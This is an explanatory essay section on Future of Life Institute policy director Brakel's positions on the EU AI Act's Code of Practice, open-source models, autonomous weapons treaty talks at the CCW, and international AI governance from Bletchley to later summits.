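Meta's refusal to sign the Code fits FLI's prediction that companies could ignore a voluntary code they disliked. But Meta still has to obey the Act. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55, while those that don't must show this in some other adequate way. The Commission fines companies for breaking the law rather than the Code, though it can consider their commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. FLI's criticism therefore applies to a code without a law behind it, which is what the three governments proposed for the early years. The 2025 Code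 is more like a guide to complying with the law, and the large number of companies that signed it, if anything, supports FLI's argument that companies respond to hard law.

FLI paid less attention to how duties can shrink while a code is being drafted. Fortune (2025) reports that in March 2025, current and former lawmakers complained that the third draft presented some mandatory tests as "entirely voluntary", including tests for large-scale discrimination and disinformation. The final Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of the four, though signatories must also look for other risks.

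Brakel's opinion of the Code is hard to document. AIDAQ lists him as a speaker at a session on the Code and systemic risk, and credits him with appearances in Politico, BBC World, Der Spiegel and the Dutch newspaper NRC. But there is no readily available op-ed by him, or press interview with him, on the Code or the delay of the Act. His Future of Life Institute (FLI) biography says he regularly posts videos about AI policy on LinkedIn, and he may well have discussed both there. FLI's recent work on enforcement has appeared under a colleague's name, as in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026).

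### Open-source models

Brakel called open source possibly the toughest question in AI governance. A developer who releases a model openly lets anyone download, run and alter it. Supporters say that this stops a few American companies from controlling the technology, and that heavy obligations would drive out the small teams and researchers who depend on open models. Docker added that if anonymous people share a model over a decentralised network, there is no company for a regulator to approach.

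Brakel began with motives, saying that some people fear corporate or government control of AI, while others fear that North Korea or a terrorist group will get hold of a dangerous model. He recommended a paper by Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who argues that companies such as Meta promote open source partly for commercial reasons. Outside developers improve these companies' technology for free, and the friendly image of the lone programmer helps them resist regulation. The warning about Meta is fair, but a university lab's objections to the same rules may still be right.

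Brakel proposed restricting only the most dangerous models. He said the United States doesn't let its nuclear physicists share everything they know about building a bomb, and that some AI models shouldn't spread either. He said it was not yet clear whether the models of 2023 made biological attacks easier, but noted that people can strip the safeguards from some open models with a little extra training.

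Brakel thought that supporters of open source feared restrictions on many models that the rules would probably not affect. The July 2023 paper was considerably stricter. It demanded an outside assessment before release, even for open-source systems, and few small teams could afford one. The final Act is closer to what Brakel said in the podcast. It exempts providers of open-source models from most documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data. The Act doesn't solve the enforcement problem that Docker raised.

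### Catastrophe and present harms

FLI's critics often say that its talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies respond to the threat of regulation by flooding the debate with future risks, whereas tobacco companies once called for more research. The Dutch academic Haselager, interviewed in Voxweb's *When it comes to AI, we are a bit like children*, thinks that fear of superintelligence distracts from how to control large American companies and the people who run them.

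Brakel has long argued that near-term and future AI safety belong together. In the 2022 Politico interview, he cited plane crashes in which pilots couldn't overrule the autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, as AI safety failures that had already happened. He blamed the Capitol riot on an algorithm that maximised engagement, though the event was more complicated than that. In *AMA*, their forum session of January 2022, Brakel and Uuk mentioned that FLI had backed a statement on bias and discrimination by the campaign group European Digital Rights. One of them, probably Brakel, wrote that work on near-term and future safety "can go hand in hand".

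By the time of the podcast, Brakel could point to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered housing and employment as well as the most advanced models, and to the similarly broad AI Act. He thought this ended the "ethics versus safety debate". He also talked at length about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm that considered people's second nationality helped put innocent families on a fraud list. The government made them repay years of benefits at once, and the authorities took children from some of them. His favourite regulatory tool, a duty on companies to identify and publish the risks of their products, would apply to both kinds of harm.

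Some prominent critics of AI hype wanted the same thing from the AI Act as FLI did. Timnit Gebru and Amba Kak, for example, signed the AI Now Institute's 2023 brief against exempting the original developers of general-purpose AI. Kayser-Bril's theory also fits FLI poorly, because FLI used talk of catastrophe to demand binding duties for AI companies.

However, a law can cover both kinds of harm and still give one priority. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, while the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Talk of extinction doesn't seem to have caused that delay. Brakel argues that one law can address everything, but it won't help job applicants much until the high-risk rules apply.

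Brakel was also more willing to compromise than his remarks about pragmatism suggest. He told Docker that the Act was right to leave out military uses, because NATO members were too divided to agree on them. But he called it a mistake that a company in Slovakia could build an AI system for export to Uganda, perhaps for surveillance, without following any of the Act's rules. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who dealt with FLI during the negotiations, told Politico in 2022 that its people were "rather pragmatic".

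## What has Brakel argued about international rules and autonomous weapons?

The AI Act doesn't cover weapons. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public or private organisations. It also excludes systems that aren't on the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. Any limits on autonomous weapons therefore have to come from elsewhere, and FLI's European office worked on a weapons treaty alongside the AI Act from the start.

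The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. If a company sells image-recognition software only to armies, the Act doesn't apply. If it also sells the software to the police, the software has to comply, although the armies' use of it remains outside the law. The exclusion also covers only AI systems, so the developer of a general-purpose model on the open market probably still has duties under the Act even if an army is a customer.

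Brakel accepted the exclusion. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in November 2023, he described the EU as a body that knows how to regulate markets but has no army. He looked to the United Nations for rules on weapons.

### Why autonomous weapons worry him

Brakel's fullest readily available statement on the subject is in the last 14 minutes of the podcast. He said armies want autonomous weapons mainly for their speed, because an army that waits for a person to approve each strike may lose to one that doesn't. He expected the technology to shift power from the great powers to smaller states and groups, since few countries can afford advanced fighter jets but almost anyone can buy small drones, and software costs little to copy.

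Brakel's moral objection came from a story told by Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons and a former soldier. In Afghanistan, the Taliban sent a girl of six or seven to scout Scharre's position. In Brakel's telling, the laws of war set no age limit, so she counted as a combatant and Scharre was allowed to shoot her, but he felt that he couldn't. Brakel concluded that programming the law into a weapon would not be enough, because a machine that followed the rules would have fired.

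Brakel also worried about accountability. If a soldier releases a swarm of 10,000 drones and one of them kills an enemy who is raising his hands to surrender, the soldier only pressed a button, perhaps expecting the swarm to act differently. With an autonomous submarine, months may pass between the order and the attack.

International security worried Brakel most. He imagined American and Chinese autonomous weapons facing each other in the Taiwan Strait, and one of them mistaking a ray of sunlight for an attack. The two sides could fight a war in seconds, with losses that might leave them almost no choice but to retaliate. He argued that armies can't properly test a weapon under battle conditions, so they can't find and fix its faults as engineers do with civilian AI. He also feared that terrorists would use autonomous weapons to attack an ethnic group.

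Brakel thought supporters of autonomous weapons often assume that only their own side will have them, or that their side's will be the best. A soldier who has lost a friend makes a persuasive case for sending a machine instead, but that case applies to fighting a weaker enemy such as ISIS. An equal opponent would have machines too.

These are mostly scenarios rather than evidence. Three years later, activists said armed drones that could strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but were not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

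### What he wanted a treaty to do

Brakel described two approaches a treaty could take, without choosing between them or calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons. It could require commanders to keep "meaningful human control" over every weapon, or it could restrict the systems that attack people. He thought systems that attack tanks or warships might be less of a problem. Their targets are military by definition, so they are much less likely to break the laws of war. He also saw their potential for genocide as very different from that of weapons that pick out individual people. His "nightmare scenario" was a swarm that hunts people with particular inherent characteristics.

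The second approach wouldn't do much about the danger that worried him most, because the systems that misread each other in the Taiwan Strait would probably be aimed at ships and aircraft, targets he found less troubling. A rule on human control would help more, but only if the United States and China both followed it.

Docker asked whether a treaty would matter if the United States and China didn't sign. Brakel said it would, for three reasons. Countries such as Turkey export autonomous weapons freely, and a norm would help the regions where those weapons end up. A large enough majority of signatories would also put pressure on countries that hadn't signed. Finally, the United States and China could use ideas from the treaty in an informal deal of their own.

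He cited the treaty against anti-personnel landmines as evidence for the second reason. The United States never joined it, but he said the international norm kept the country from using landmines outside the Korean Peninsula. This example is weaker than it sounds because the norm, which did restrain countries for years, has held less well where governments fear a major war. The first Trump administration dropped the American limit in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

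The only record of Brakel's briefings to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva and to the Bundestag's Defence Committee is his AIDAQ speaker biography, which gives no dates or details of what he said. FLI published *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* in 2024, which covers common myths and the history of the talks, but it isn't evidence of what Brakel said in Geneva.

### Two routes to a treaty

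The expert group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty that 128 countries have ratified. The treaty's members add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before armies had put them into service, which is roughly what campaigners want for autonomous weapons. But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

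The other route is the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Its resolutions don't bind states, but it can call a conference to negotiate a treaty that binds those who join. This produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The choice is therefore between a forum that includes the military powers but gives each a veto, and one that can act without them.

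In the podcast, Brakel was encouraged by a General Assembly resolution that had just passed its committee stage with, he thought, more than 160 votes in favour and six against. The actual count was 164 to 5. Members of the German parliament pointed out, in a question that the Deutscher Bundestag (2024) published, that the resolution neither banned nor regulated autonomous weapons but, among other things, asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. They also accused their own government of introducing restrictive wording and definitions that were hardly usable in practice.

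Support for such resolutions has stayed high, as Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows for 2026. Fewer states have committed to negotiating on a particular text. The CCW's expert group had been working since 2024 on a draft that its Dutch chair kept revising. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That was up from 42 a year earlier.

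### The 2026 review conference

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was the obvious place to begin negotiating one, and the ICRC urged states to do so in a paper (ICRC 2026).

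Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition had cast doubt on the expert group's September session. But the next day, all 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, an Ireland-led group of 50 states, including Germany, asked for a firm mandate to negotiate. The group wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

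*UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked the conference for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. At first, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, the proposed "protocol" had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m., the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone.

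On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether it will be binding. ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, though she said one could see the glass as half empty. Tegmark, rather than Brakel, gave FLI's reaction, complaining that states were content to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

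Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now look outside the CCW. The landmine treaty is one precedent, as it came from separate talks after the CCW had agreed only to weaker limits. Russia and the United States would probably not join a treaty made that way, so Brakel's claim that it would still be worth having matters more now than in 2023.

### Is existing law enough?

Brakel told Docker that there was "no regulation around autonomous weapons whatsoever". This is an overstatement, because international humanitarian law applies to every weapon. Armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and must take precautions before an attack. A commander who releases a swarm of autonomous weapons that can't tell soldiers from civilians is already breaking the law.

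Opponents of a treaty build on this. The United States largely wants each country to set its own controls in line with humanitarian law, Bot Mutiny reports, and the Pentagon has its own working group on autonomous weapons. American diplomats also argued, in a 2018 paper for the expert group, that autonomy could protect civilians by making attacks more precise. That is possible, and a badly drafted ban could prevent that benefit.

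*Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, from the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, reports that the Philippines called existing norms "ill-equipped" for the way war is changing and that Algeria wanted new rules.

Brakel's examples support these governments' case to different degrees. The swarm that kills a surrendering soldier is the weakest example, because the killing is already illegal and the difficulty is deciding whom to punish. A treaty could settle that, but so could clearer national rules on command. The Afghan girl is a stronger example, because on Brakel's reading existing law would have allowed her death. The accidental war over Taiwan is stronger still, because humanitarian law governs how armies fight and does little to stop two machines from starting a war that neither government wants.

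### China and the Bletchley summit

Brakel thought that AI more broadly also needed international rules and that China had to help make them. The British government invited China to the first day of its two-day AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Shortly before the summit, Brakel said, it extended the invitation to the smaller and more important second day. FLI had strongly recommended including China. He argued that misuse and loss of control threaten every country, so the two sides could find common ground on these risks even if they disagreed about much else in AI policy. He was pleased to see Chinese and American officials share a podium, which he didn't think would have happened at a summit in Beijing or Washington.

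He also saw governments competing to write the rules. The EU had its AI Act, China had issued regulations, and American officials feared a repeat of data privacy, where the EU had acted first and left them with little influence. Brakel worried that China would gather one group of countries and the United States another. He said rules for a technology that crosses borders need consistent enforcement, and he warned against "two or three different processes" running side by side.

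Brakel called the United States the outlier, because China already had binding rules and the EU would soon have them. But he also said he was no expert on China, and that some of its rules were meant to keep AI models' output in line with the government's values. A government can have strict AI rules for reasons that have little to do with safety, so China's rules are weak evidence that it would accept international ones.

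### From declarations to institutions

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China, signed a statement on the potentially catastrophic risks of AI. Brakel called this a milestone but warned that the ceremony "doesn't create enforcement agencies or hard law". He said the next summits would show whether binding agreements and agencies were possible. He similarly criticized President Biden's executive order for giving much of the work to a standards institute with no enforcement power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

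Brakel wanted international institutions to do three jobs. The first was to develop advanced AI jointly, with government involvement, as European countries do in particle physics at CERN. He preferred this to a national project under one president, and thought governments could limit the computing power of private rivals to stop those rivals from taking greater risks. The second was to build agreement about the dangers. Many people at Bletchley wanted an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but he was "not too excited", because industry had managed to polarise climate science, and AI leaves less time to recover from that. The third was enforcement, which he considered the hardest.

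Brakel would start an AI agreement with the countries whose AI exposes the world to the most risk and add others later, because waiting for all 193 UN members would take too long. This is nearly the opposite of his approach to autonomous weapons, where he would go ahead with a large majority even if the most powerful countries stayed out. The difference makes some sense, because many countries can build or buy armed drones, while only a few can train the most advanced models, and an AI agreement without those few would regulate almost nothing. But it also means that a refusal by the United States or China would do far more damage to his plans for AI than to a weapons treaty.

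It is also hard to reconcile with his concern for everyone else. He compared AI to nuclear weapons, which could cause a nuclear winter in countries that never had a say in them. He hoped that the summits and a new UN advisory body would do better, but doubted that they would "reach perfection".

The later summits produced more promises than rules:

- **Seoul, May 2024.** Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes.
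- **Paris, February 2025.** The organisers shifted attention from safety towards investment and economic opportunity. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not.
- **New Delhi, February 2026.** The United States and China both signed the declaration, which is not binding.

None of these meetings set up an agency with enforcement powers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but the treaty does not cover national defence.

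The rival processes Brakel feared have begun to appear. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. A month later, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI. Like the IPCC, it assesses evidence and can't enforce anything.
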